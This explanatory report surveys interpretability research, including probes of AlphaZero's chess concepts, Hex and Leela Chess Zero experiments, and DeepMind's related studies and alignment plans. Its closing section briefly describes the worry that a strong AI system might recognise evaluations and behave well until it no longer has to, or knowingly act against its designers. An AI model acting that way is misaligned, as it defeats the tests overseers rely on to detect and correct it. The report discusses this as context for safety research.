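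The checkpoint from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000. Kramnik thought the weaker version valued pieces only crudely in complicated positions, so it entered bad exchanges and lost material.

The checkpoint from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik thought the main difference was in king safety, although he also found the stronger version somewhat better at everything. The weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks.

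The version from 128,000 steps was even better at predicting which attacks would work. When the 64,000-step version sacrificed material for an attack, the later version sometimes accepted it, defended well and won with the extra material. The journal reports 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, but these add up to 80 games, not 100. The preprint doesn't give results for these games, so it can't be used to check which number is wrong. If the wins and losses are right, there must have been 40 draws.

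Kramnik's comments agree with the value regression, in which material came before king safety. The agreement is useful because he worked from complete games and did not know the other results. But his comments are one expert's opinion of one training run, and he knew which stages he was comparing, or could probably have guessed from the quality of play.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, such as winning a piece in a few forced moves, before positional play, which depends on slower advantages. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. The researchers had consecutive checkpoints play each other in 1,000 games from each set, at about one second per move. The table shows the results for the later checkpoint in each match. The last column gives the same results in Elo points, the usual measure of chess strength.

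| Match | Openings | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

In both matches, the later checkpoint had a slightly larger advantage in the tactical openings. McGrath and colleagues called this circumstantial evidence for Kramnik's view and said that other explanations were possible. If tactics came first, the positional gains should eventually exceed the tactical ones, but they had not by 128,000 steps. The researchers suggested that positional play might develop later because the search initially uses its simulations on many bad moves, and can look far enough ahead for positional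 play only once the network has learned to discard them.

### Looking without a list of concepts

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to test for, so McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation to look for recurring patterns in the activations without labels. Each layer has 256 activations for each square of the board. The method approximates these 256 numbers as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns, called factors, with no negative weights.

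Suppose each square had only three activations and there were two factors, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A square with activations (4, 3, 3) would contain two units of the first factor and one of the second. A person can shade each of the 64 squares on a chessboard by how much of one factor it contains, then try to work out what the shaded squares have in common.

The researchers calculated 36 factors for each of the 20 layers from 10,000 positions. In layer 1, one factor shows some of the diagonal moves available to the side to move, but only up to three squares and mostly in one direction. In layer 3, another shows all of the opponent's diagonal moves, which is consistent with the gradual rise in probe scores for threats. A second factor in layer 3 seems to count the opponent's pieces that can move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges. In layer 18, one factor seems to mark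 good squares to move to, including one with an undefended enemy queen.

The preprint also followed single activations through the network. The researchers used 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games to measure which pieces on which squares tended to be present when an activation was high. One activation linked to the square e4 responded to opposing pawns in the centre in all 20 layers, so the network apparently kept this information unchanged. Another responded at first to an opposing bishop in the centre and, by the end of the network, to a knight on c3 that attacks e4. These findings are also correlations, but they come closer to describing what individual parts of the network do than the probes did.

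Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. The researchers said this might be because they had chosen the wrong number of factors, because activations deep in the network no longer corresponded to their squares, or because some factors were too complex to understand without first understanding the earlier layers. They added that even the readable factors needed quantitative tests before an interpretation could be treated as settled. McGrath told ChessBase that there were "loads of factors we don't understand yet" and that the team did not know how the factors related to each other.

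The probes left the same gap, since most of their gains came before layer 10. The study therefore explains the first half of the network much better than the second, where AlphaZero uses its information about the position to choose a move. Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seemed to use patterns that make little sense to people, and that human players might be missing something important. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) followed this up by searching AlphaZero's activations for concepts absent from human games, then testing whether four leading grandmasters could learn them from example positions.

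## Do the probes show that AlphaZero uses these concepts?

If a probe predicts king safety well, AlphaZero's activations must contain information about king safety in a form that a linear model can read. The claim that the network represents king safety is stronger, because it means that some pattern in the activations follows king safety itself and not just something that tends to accompany it. The claim that the network uses the concept is stronger still, because it means that the network's moves would change if that pattern changed.

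McGrath and colleagues showed that many concepts can be read from AlphaZero's activations. The probes' scores rose during training and exceeded those of probes trained on the board input, which is some evidence that AlphaZero represents the concepts. The study did not test whether the network uses them. In the journal version, they said that concept-based methods show correlation, not causation. Causal versions exist, but they would have required assuming in advance what influences what inside the network, and that assumption could have been wrong.

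### What high and low scores leave open

Many chess concepts are correlated, so even a high probe score is ambiguous. Suppose, for illustration, that king safety has a correlation of 0.9 with the number of enemy pieces near the king, and that a layer records only that number. A linear probe for king safety could still reach an r² of 0.9², or 0.81. The comparisons in the chess study would not reveal the mistake. If the network learned to count the nearby pieces during training, the score for king safety would rise during training too, and a probe for random labels would still score zero. Researchers can check only for confounders they have thought of, by testing the probe on positions where the two concepts don't go together.

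McGrath and colleagues also acknowledged that there is no threshold score above which a network counts as representing a concept. An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. The network might have a slightly different version of the concept, the same concept in a form that is only partly linear, or several related concepts that together predict most of the variation.

Low scores are ambiguous too, because the penalty on the probe's weights makes it harder for the probe to fit concepts that depend on many squares, such as those about pawns. A probe that can read the whole concept from one activation, with a weight of 1, incurs a penalty of λ, while a probe that has to add up one activation from each of the 64 squares, each with a weight of 1, incurs a penalty of 64λ.

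### The pinned queen

The ideal test of whether a network uses a concept would be to change only that concept and see whether the output changes. McGrath and colleagues used the example of a pinned queen to explain why this is difficult in chess. A queen is pinned if it stands between its own king and, say, an enemy rook, so it cannot leave the line without exposing the king. The only ways to remove the pin are to move or take away one of these three pieces or to put another piece between them. Taking away the rook changes the material balance, and moving it changes which squares it attacks. If AlphaZero then prefers a different move, the reason could be the missing pin or any of the other changes.

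Researchers could instead leave the board unchanged and edit the activations, for example by shifting them in the direction the probe associates with a pin. But this may produce a combination of activations that no chess position would cause, and the network's reaction may reveal little about how it normally plays. If the probe has learned a confounder, the edit will change that too.

### Testing concepts through play in Hex

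One way around the problem is to build positions in which a program can win only by acting on a concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) combined such tests with probes in the game of Hex. Two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite edges. The researchers, all at Brown University, worked at the same time as the chess team. They studied an AlphaZero-type program that Andy Jones, who was on neither team, had trained on a 9-by-9 board.

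The researchers chose nine concepts that Hex players teach to beginners. The simplest is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces do not touch but both border the same two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the opponent cannot stop the pieces from connecting.

Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per concept for the probes, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered at random. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but made the patterns meaningless in Hex. The score was the difference in probe accuracy between the original and rearranged boards. This control is more demanding than random labels because the labels on the rearranged boards still follow a rule that a probe could learn.

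The researchers then built 100 boards per concept to test how the program played. For most concepts, the opponent made threats, and the program won if it gave the replies the concept called for and lost otherwise. By the end of training, it could use all of these concepts to win. It did worse with "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. Probes also detected the dead-cell concepts less well than the others. Training only to win does little to discourage pointless moves in a game the program is winning anyway.

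Play improved about halfway through training, before probe accuracy did, and the program with search improved before the network alone. Lovering and colleagues concluded that the search seems to discover concepts and that the network learns them later by imitating the search. A program of this type can therefore act on a concept before probes can detect it in the network, so a win does not show that the network's representation caused it.

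The researchers did not claim that the probes show AlphaZero uses these concepts. They had not tested whether the program misplays a concept on the same boards where its network fails to recognise it. They also pointed out that all the winning tests could be described simply as blocking a chain that the opponent has almost finished, so a program that knew only this might pass without distinguishing a bridge from the more complicated patterns. However, they noted that results differed somewhat between concepts and that the program had to play the right pattern to make the block.

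The Hex study may also help explain why few of the chess probes improved in AlphaZero's later layers. In the Hex network, probes for patterns that could win the game immediately worked best in the final layers, while probes for patterns that would matter only later worked best in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues saw a similar order in the chess plots, where probes for check peaked in higher layers than probes for material imbalance. One of their two suggested explanations is that short-term concepts feed directly into the choice of a move, but they left this to future work.

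### Changing activations in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues overwrote Leela Chess Zero's activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position, the kind of intervention that the chess and Hex studies lacked.

This was practical partly because Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and processes the 64 squares as separate items, as a language model does with pieces of text. Researchers can therefore replace the activations for one square without changing those for the other 63. Leela normally receives earlier positions as well as the current one, which makes it harder to construct a believable altered position, so Jenner and colleagues adjusted the network to use only the current position. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which used the same 15-layer version, the adjusted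 network performs as well as the original.

This method reduces the problems of the pinned queen but doesn't remove them. The replacement activations come from a real position, so the network could produce each set by itself. But the network still processes a mixture of two positions, which never happens in a game. The result is convincing because replacing activations did damage mainly at a few squares that mattered for the solution. If the mixture simply confused the network, replacing any square should do roughly the same damage.

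In the selected puzzles, Leela's choice of the first move therefore depends on information about a later move. The experiments do not show that Leela uses king safety or any other concept from Stockfish's list.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated these tests on its "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network still assigns the right move some probability. If look-ahead produces that probability, disrupting look-ahead should reduce it, so the tests can detect look-ahead even where something else has outweighed it. Information can therefore affect a network's output without determining its top move, and a researcher who looked only at that move would miss the effect.

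### When a formula does not match what the network knows

Even a perfect causal test requires a clearly defined concept. Chess programmers have spent decades turning human ideas into functions, but nobody has written comparable functions for whether an answer is honest or a plan is reckless, so the approach may be hard to extend to domains with vaguer concepts. McGrath and colleagues partly addressed this problem by extracting patterns from AlphaZero without labels. They called this a first step towards discovering concepts automatically, though most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

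Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, studied Stockfish 14.1, which can evaluate positions with either a hand-written function or a neural network. They calculated the 13 scores that make up the hand-written evaluation for 100,000 positions and tried to predict the network's evaluation from a weighted sum of them. The sum explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations.

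They also estimated how much each score contributed to r², averaged over all possible combinations with the other scores. King safety contributed 0.086 to the prediction of the hand-written evaluation but only 0.019 to that of the network. (Such contributions should add up to the r² of the full prediction. For the network they add up to 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with "less than half", but king safety contributes little on either figure.)

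The low score for king safety could mean that the network gives it little weight. Pálsson and Björnsson checked this by looking at positions where the two evaluations clearly favored opposite sides. The hand-written function often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and the network evaluated these attacks more realistically. The researchers concluded that the network does account for king safety but assesses it differently and better. They inspected the positions by hand and did not identify the network's own method. Still, their finding is a concrete reason not to infer from a low score for a Stockfish formula that a network lacks the concept.

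The probes gave a more encouraging result for a score called "winnable", which lowers the evaluation in endings that are hard to win. It was the second most important score for predicting the network's evaluation, and a probe after the first layer read it more than four times as well as a probe on the input. The space score added very little to the prediction, and its readability hardly improved. If this pattern held for many concepts, it would suggest that networks make the concepts they use easier to read, but two scores are not much evidence.

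The network also recognised forks and mating attacks without any search. Because it has no policy output, this shows that a network can learn such tactics without also learning to choose moves. Pálsson and Björnsson contrasted this with the chess study, which they read as attributing AlphaZero's similar abilities to learning move selection and position evaluation together.

### Finding concepts without labels

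*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) shares five of its six authors with the original chess study. It is the journal version of their 2023 work on finding concepts absent from human games. It uses information from AlphaZero's own search in place of the list of human concepts.

Schut and colleagues took the continuation that the search preferred and a worse one from the same position, and recorded the network's activations at each step of both. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as small a total size as possible, that satisfies

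v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

z⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred continuation, z⁻ for those in the worse one, and the dot for a weighted sum, as in a linear probe. In an invented example with three activations, the values are (3, 1, 2) in the preferred continuation and (1, 1, 4) in the worse one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give sums of 3 and 1, so they pick out something that AlphaZero's plan increases. Weights of zero would also satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the preferred continuation has to score higher by some margin. The researchers reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.

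Most lists of weights found this way are uninteresting because they describe familiar ideas or fit only one position. The researchers therefore looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, starting from positions where two strong versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by testing whether another network could learn them. For each concept, they collected positions in which the concept's weights fit AlphaZero's plan. The student was the latest earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that agreed with its best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved significantly less. In the paper's examples, brief training on one concept brought the student to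 a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play to reach. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter measured novelty. The researchers summarised the activations from human games as a set of basic directions, did the same for AlphaZero's games, and checked which set reconstructed the concept's weights more accurately. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set always did better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The filter relies on evidence that AlphaZero's games are more varied at layer 19, where they spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. Human games had spanned slightly more at the input.

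These steps make it likely that each surviving concept captures something useful for choosing moves. They do not show that AlphaZero itself relies on the concept, because the researchers changed the student's training and did not alter the concept inside AlphaZero. The researchers listed the difficulty of establishing causal links as a general limitation of concept-based explanations.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

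Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

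| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. Although the detour seems to waste time, the pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

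The researchers called the study a proof of concept. The final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones, and studying AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues thought that such experienced players, who routinely look for unusual ideas, would be less affected by this priming than others. Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group that learned from random positions, so the experiment cannot separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

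The work answers part of the objection about hand-written concepts, since nobody had to define its concepts in advance. It relies on resources that are hard to find elsewhere, including a search that ranks alternative plans and a teacher that plays better than any human. It also didn't produce definitions afterwards. The researchers described the concept behind the bishop manoeuvre only loosely and conceded that it may not be clear what its examples have in common.

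### Which networks use which concepts?

| Network | Are the concepts readable? | Does the network represent them? | Do its moves depend on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | Yes, many human concepts | Probably, though confounders remain possible | Untested by intervention |
| Jones's program, Hex | Yes, most clearly the patterns that help a player connect | Probably | The program can win with them, but the network's part in this is unclear |
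| Stockfish 14.1's network | Some, but king safety and threats only poorly | Perhaps in versions of its own | Only correlations with its evaluation |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes, a later move in selected puzzles | Yes | Yes, in those puzzles |

The best causal evidence thus comes from Leela's network, not AlphaZero's, and concerns information about future moves rather than strategic concepts. It makes look-ahead in AlphaZero's network more plausible, since the two programs have a similar overall design. But the mechanism may differ, because AlphaZero's network passes information between neighbouring squares, layer by layer, while Leela's can connect distant squares directly. King safety, mobility and the other human concepts in the original study can be read from AlphaZero's network, which probably represents many of them, but the evidence doesn't show that its moves depend on them.

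## Which other DeepMind studies tried to explain models, and which were presented as safety work?

Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind researchers published several other studies that tried to explain trained models, on subjects ranging from coin tosses to handwritten letters. DeepMind's existing scheme for technical AI safety had a place for this work. According to *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, the blog's opening article by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance.

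Specification concerns whether a system's purpose matches what its designers want. Robustness concerns whether it keeps working safely when conditions change, and assurance concerns whether people can monitor and control it while it runs. Ortega and Maini put interpretability under assurance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts AI safety problems into the same three groups.

DeepMind's safety researchers thus counted interpretability as part of their field three years before the chess study, but they didn't necessarily organise the studies that followed. Almost any paper that explains a model would fit under assurance, whatever its purpose, so the papers' methods, author lists and stated reasons are better evidence than that category.

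### Comparing a network's memory with a known algorithm

Suppose a network watches 20 tosses of a coin and has to predict each one. Every round uses a new coin with an unknown bias, so the network has to learn to adapt to each coin while its parameters stay fixed during the round. Training on many such rounds is a form of meta-learning.

If every bias is equally likely at the start, the best possible prediction after h heads and t tails is

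P(heads next) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2).

A Bayes-optimal agent always makes the best possible use of its evidence. With coins, it only has to remember the number of heads (h) and tails (t). Ortega and others argued in 2019 that meta-training should produce agents that behave this way and keep track of such quantities internally. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this claim on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, and in the other four the agent chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. The agents were recurrent networks, which read one input at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next.

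The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. But two programs can give the same answers and still work differently, so the researchers also compared what the agents kept in memory. They borrowed a definition from theoretical computer science. Let s be the memory of machine N and x its next input, and let g give a machine's next memory and f its output. Machine M simulates N if there is a translation φ from N's memories to M's such that

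φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s)) and f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s)).

The first equation means that translating the memory before or after the next input leads to the same result. The second means that the two machines give the same output.

The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads show why the direction of the translation matters. After either one, the optimal agent stores the counts, two heads and one tail, and predicts heads with probability 3/5. A network might also store the order, and so have a different memory after each sequence. Both memories translate into the counts (2, 1), so the optimal agent can simulate the network. Translating in the other direction fails because (2, 1) would have to translate into two different memories.

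Mikulik and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They gave both agents the same inputs and trained a small neural network to translate between them. The optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate the optimal agents accurately. The researchers suspected that the networks remembered more than they needed because nothing in training rewarded them for forgetting.

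A flexible translator can make two memories look more alike than they are. In the tasks with two options, memories from untrained networks often translated about as well as those from trained ones. The researchers attributed this to large recurrent networks with random parameters giving almost every history of inputs its own memory, from which a translator can recover the counts. A good match between memories therefore means little unless the outputs also match.

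This study went further than the chess probes, which looked for single concepts, by comparing a network's whole procedure with a known algorithm. One of its tests resembles an intervention. The researchers translated the optimal agent's memory into the network's format and checked what the network would output from it, to see whether the network could simulate the optimal agent. However, the method needs a second agent that people already understand. Mikulik and colleagues pointed out that optimal solutions are usually unavailable for more complex tasks, though researchers could still compare two trained agents.

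The abstract presents the work as a test of a theory about meta-learning and does not mention safety. The introduction mentions safety once, listing it after the choice of network design and training tasks as something the findings could inform. A closing section on broader impact calls understanding advanced AI systems "of paramount importance for safe deployment". It suggests that if researchers could group equivalent agents into classes, a finding about one agent would apply to its whole class, which might help with automatic monitoring.

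### Finding out what drives an agent

Five months later, all seven of that paper's authors published a technical report with two others. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) lists their affiliation as "AGI Safety Analysis, DeepMind". The seven include Ortega, McGrath and Vladimir Mikulik, the first author of the 2020 paper.

The report's main example is an agent in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. The floor is sand when the pill is on the left and grass when it is on the right. An agent that always finds the pill may be looking for it, or may have learned to turn left on sand and right on grass. Both rules lead to the same turns, so nobody can tell which one the agent follows by watching it in these mazes.

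Déletang and colleagues separated the two by moving the pill without changing the floor. In the notation of causal analysis, P(T = left | R = left) is the probability that the agent turns left when the pill happens to be on the left. P(T = left | do(R = left)) is the probability that it turns left when an experimenter has put the pill there. With F for the type of floor,

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f).

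In the original mazes, a pill on the left always comes with sand, so an agent that looks only at the floor turns left every time. When the experimenter places the pill, the floor is sand only half the time, and the formula gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The researchers had trained agent A only in the two original mazes and agent B in all four combinations of floor and pill position. Without interference, both turned left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. When the experimenters placed the pill there, agent B's probability stayed at 0.996 and agent A's fell to 0.536. Setting the floor instead had the opposite effect, since agent A followed the floor about 99% of the time and agent B only about half the time. (The description of the mazes pairs sand with the left end, but the table of results pairs grass with it. One of them must have the labels the wrong way round, which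 does not affect the conclusion.)

Another of the six examples concerned memory. An agent saw a sand or grass tile at the start of a wide corridor, and the tile determined which way it had to turn at the far end. One agent without internal memory still turned correctly at least 97% of the time. The researchers suspected that it walked along one wall or the other depending on the tile, so that its position stored the information. When they tested this by pushing it to the opposite wall partway along, it turned correctly only 10.7% of the time after one type of tile and 0.4% after the other, while an agent with internal memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time. Someone who had only watched the agents might have concluded that both remembered the tile.

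Déletang and colleagues intended their method to improve safety. They wanted analysts to be able to "explain, predict, and preempt failure modes", and compared their experiments to the trials a new medical treatment has to pass. They also said their own past mistakes in interpreting agents had motivated the work.

The researchers called their explanations mechanistic because they describe causes and effects. But in all six examples, the analyst changes only the agent's surroundings or actions, without looking inside the agent. The explanations use everyday ideas, such as an agent's preference for green apples over red ones, and do not refer to activations. The researchers noted that an analyst could also intervene on an agent's internal state, but they did not do so. The report therefore provides causal evidence, which the AlphaZero probes lacked, but unlike the probes, it does not examine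 the inside of the network.

Treating the agent as a closed box also limits what the method can find. An analyst has to guess what might drive the agent and then build a situation in which the competing explanations predict different behaviour. In the maze, it was obvious that the floor might matter, but Déletang and colleagues did not expect hypotheses to be so obvious in general. They described the work as labour-intensive and said it was unclear how to automate it. They thought the approach could extend to language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, but that suitable hypotheses and interventions would be harder to find there.

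### Where in-context learning comes from

Large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. This ability is called in-context learning. The networks in the 2020 coin study adapted similarly, but they had to do so to perform well in training, whereas nobody had designed language models' training to produce this ability. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the training data.

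Natural language is bursty, meaning that a rare word tends to appear several times in one passage and then not again for a long time. To test whether this matters, the researchers trained small transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their number labels and then one more character, whose label the network had to predict.

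In bursty sequences, the final character had already appeared three times with its label, so the network could find the answer in the sequence. A second character also appeared three times, so that choosing the most common label would not work. In the other sequences, the characters were random, and the network usually had to rely on labels stored in its parameters. Because each character kept the same label throughout training, the network could also solve the bursty sequences using its parameters.

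The researchers then tested the two ways of learning separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the network two characters it had never seen, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The network then had to label another drawing of one of them, where random guessing would be right half the time. To test what the network had stored in its parameters, they used familiar characters with their usual labels and left the character it had to label out of the examples.

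A larger share of bursty sequences in training improved in-context learning but worsened recall of stored labels. The network also needed many different characters. In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and mirrored versions brought the number to 12,800. It also improved when drawings of the same character varied more, which surprised the researchers because variation makes the task harder. The variation apparently made memorising labels even harder than learning in context.

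So far, a network that was good at one kind of learning was bad at the other, although large language models do both. Chan and colleagues found a way to combine them by making some characters much more common than others. They set the frequency of the character with rank x in proportion to

1 / x^α.

All characters are equally common when α is 0, but when α is 1, the most common character appears twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow the α = 1 curve. At this value, the network stored the labels of common characters in its parameters and still learned new ones in context. The researchers warned that the best value of α might differ under other training conditions.

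The type of network also mattered. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same data, never did better than guessing on the in-context test, even after an extensive search for better settings. This is consistent with the coin results, because every coin was new and those networks could succeed only by adapting, whereas Chan's networks could also memorize the fixed labels during training.

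These experiments changed the training data, so they support causal claims about where in-context learning comes from, at least in small networks that label images. They do not show how a trained transformer does in-context learning, because the researchers measured accuracy and did not examine activations.

Chan and colleagues hoped to contribute to a scientific understanding of language models, to help others produce in-context learning outside language, and perhaps to inspire research on how infants learn. They did not present the work as safety research, and in the paper's checklist they marked the question about negative societal impacts as not applicable. None of them worked on the 2020 paper, the 2021 report or the chess study. Their closest link to that work is co-author Jane Wang, who is thanked for comments in both earlier papers.

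### The stated aims of the chess study

In the preprint of the chess study, McGrath and colleagues gave the prospects of interpretability as one of two main reasons for examining AlphaZero. If human concepts appeared even in AlphaZero's network, they would probably appear in other strong networks too. If they did not, a deeper investigation would probably not be worth the effort, and researchers might be able to offer only plausible stories about a network's decisions instead of explanations of its actual calculations.

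The researchers also hoped to learn from AlphaZero. A system that outperforms people may have found patterns that nobody knows and that could be useful elsewhere. Both the preprint and the journal version end with the question of whether researchers can go beyond finding human knowledge and "learn something new". Schut and colleagues later tried this by teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

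The emphasis shifted between versions. The original abstract, which ChessBase reprinted in November 2021, raises the question of what "superhuman neural network agents" learn and includes a warning that people may be unable to understand faithful explanations of them. A later revision of the preprint replaces "superhuman" with "sophisticated". The journal abstract leaves out the warning. It begins with Alan Turing's conjecture that a chess machine could learn from its own experience, then raises the questions of how AlphaZero did so and whether it learned anything like a human understanding of the game.

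Neither version mentions AI alignment or catastrophic risk in its main text. The preprint uses "alignment" to mean a match between two things, such as a network's activations and a human concept, or an explanation and the model's actual reasoning. The word "safety" refers to the safety of the king in chess.

McGrath or his co-authors may still have had safety in mind. McGrath had signed the causal analysis report as a member of AGI Safety Analysis eight months before the chess preprint appeared. The preprint also thanks Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the 2021 report. But the preprint doesn't connect the work to safety, even when it explains why interpretability matters for systems that exceed human performance. It discusses discovering useful patterns instead.

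The chess press presented the study in a similar way. ChessBase recalled how the psychologist Adrian de Groot had asked leading players to explain their thinking. It conceded that nobody can interview AlphaZero, but said that a network never gets tired and that researchers can store all of its internal activity, while recordings of human brains are very incomplete. These are reasons why AlphaZero is convenient for scientists to study, and they would apply equally to a network that posed no danger.

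### Been Kim's later case for alignment

Been Kim, who worked on the chess study at Google Brain, connected it to alignment two years later in a December talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023). Kim compared people and machines to speakers from different cultures, using the example of the Korean word *jeong*, a kind of affection that grows slowly and lies somewhere between liking and loving. To explain it properly, a Korean speaker has to teach the listener something about Korean culture.

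Kim used H for what humans know and M for what machines know. People may care about a value that a machine has no concept for, or a machine may represent the value in a form that people can't understand. Kim also expected unwelcome surprises to come mostly from M − H, what only machines know. On this view, people have to learn some of the machine's concepts before they can reliably communicate their values to it, and interpretability is "at the core" of that communication. Kim cited the chess study as evidence that H and M overlap, and the work with grandmasters as a first attempt to teach people something from M − H.

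Kim's argument connects learning from superhuman systems with safety, since the same new concepts could help people benefit from machines and prepare for their failures. But the talk is poor evidence of why the team studied AlphaZero in 2021. Kim also described a different problem from the one that worried DeepMind's alignment team. Kim was concerned with machines that misunderstand people because the two lack shared concepts, while the alignment team worried about failures of intent alignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its designers' wishes. Teaching people a machine's concepts might help them notice such a system, but Kim did not make that argument.

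Kim also criticized earlier interpretability research, including some of Kim's own. One popular family of methods highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network. Kim and others found in 2018 that replacing the network's trained parameters with random ones barely changed how the highlighted images looked. Kim concluded that researchers had developed many methods without a clear goal to measure them against. Chess made a clear goal possible, because the team could test whether grandmasters chose different moves after studying AlphaZero's.

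### How scattered was the work?

The studies used very different methods but shared more authors than their subjects suggest. Essentially one group wrote the 2020 and 2021 papers, and McGrath also co-led the chess study. Only the work on in-context learning came from a separate group. The one paper written mainly for safety did not examine a network's internals, and safety had a minor role or none in the two that did.

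| Study | Method | Group | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikulik and colleagues, 2020 | Translate between a network's memory and that of an optimal agent | Seven DeepMind researchers, all also authors of the 2021 report | Test a theory of meta-learning, with safety as a further benefit |
| Déletang and colleagues, 2021 | Change an agent's surroundings or actions and measure its behaviour | AGI Safety Analysis, DeepMind | Safety |
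| McGrath and colleagues, 2021 | Probe activations for human concepts and study play during training | DeepMind and Google Brain, with Vladimir Kramnik | Find out whether strong networks hold human concepts, and learn from them |
| Chan and colleagues, 2022 | Change the training data and measure what the network learns | DeepMind, with authors also at University College London and Stanford | Explain in-context learning and extend it beyond language |

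## Why did the alignment team want to read models' internal reasoning?

Déletang and colleagues could find out what an agent in a maze was looking for by moving the reward. That kind of test may fail on a much stronger system, which might recognise the test and behave well until it no longer has to. In 2022, members of DeepMind's two alignment teams explained in a series of posts why this worried them and why they wanted to see how a model reaches its decisions. Vika (2022), in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, collected the posts. (Vika is the forum name of Victoria Krakovna, a member of the Alignment Team.)

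### What the teams planned in May 2022

Shah and Irving's hiring post listed seven current projects of the Alignment Team. One was to develop tools for understanding how large language models work, "along similar lines as Anthropic's work". For this project, the team followed Anthropic's example rather than that of DeepMind's chess study. Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees started in 2021, was trying to work out the algorithms inside transformers, which is mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense. One of its best-known results concerned induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

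Two of the other projects had a related aim. One tested the value of process-based feedback, in which people reward a model for how it reaches an answer and not just for the answer. The other examined what could go wrong if AI became so advanced that people could judge its work only by the outcomes.

The team's rule for new projects required an explanation of how each one would reduce existential risk. The post doesn't include one for the interpretability project, but the Scalable Alignment Team's plan, in the same post, contains most of such an argument.

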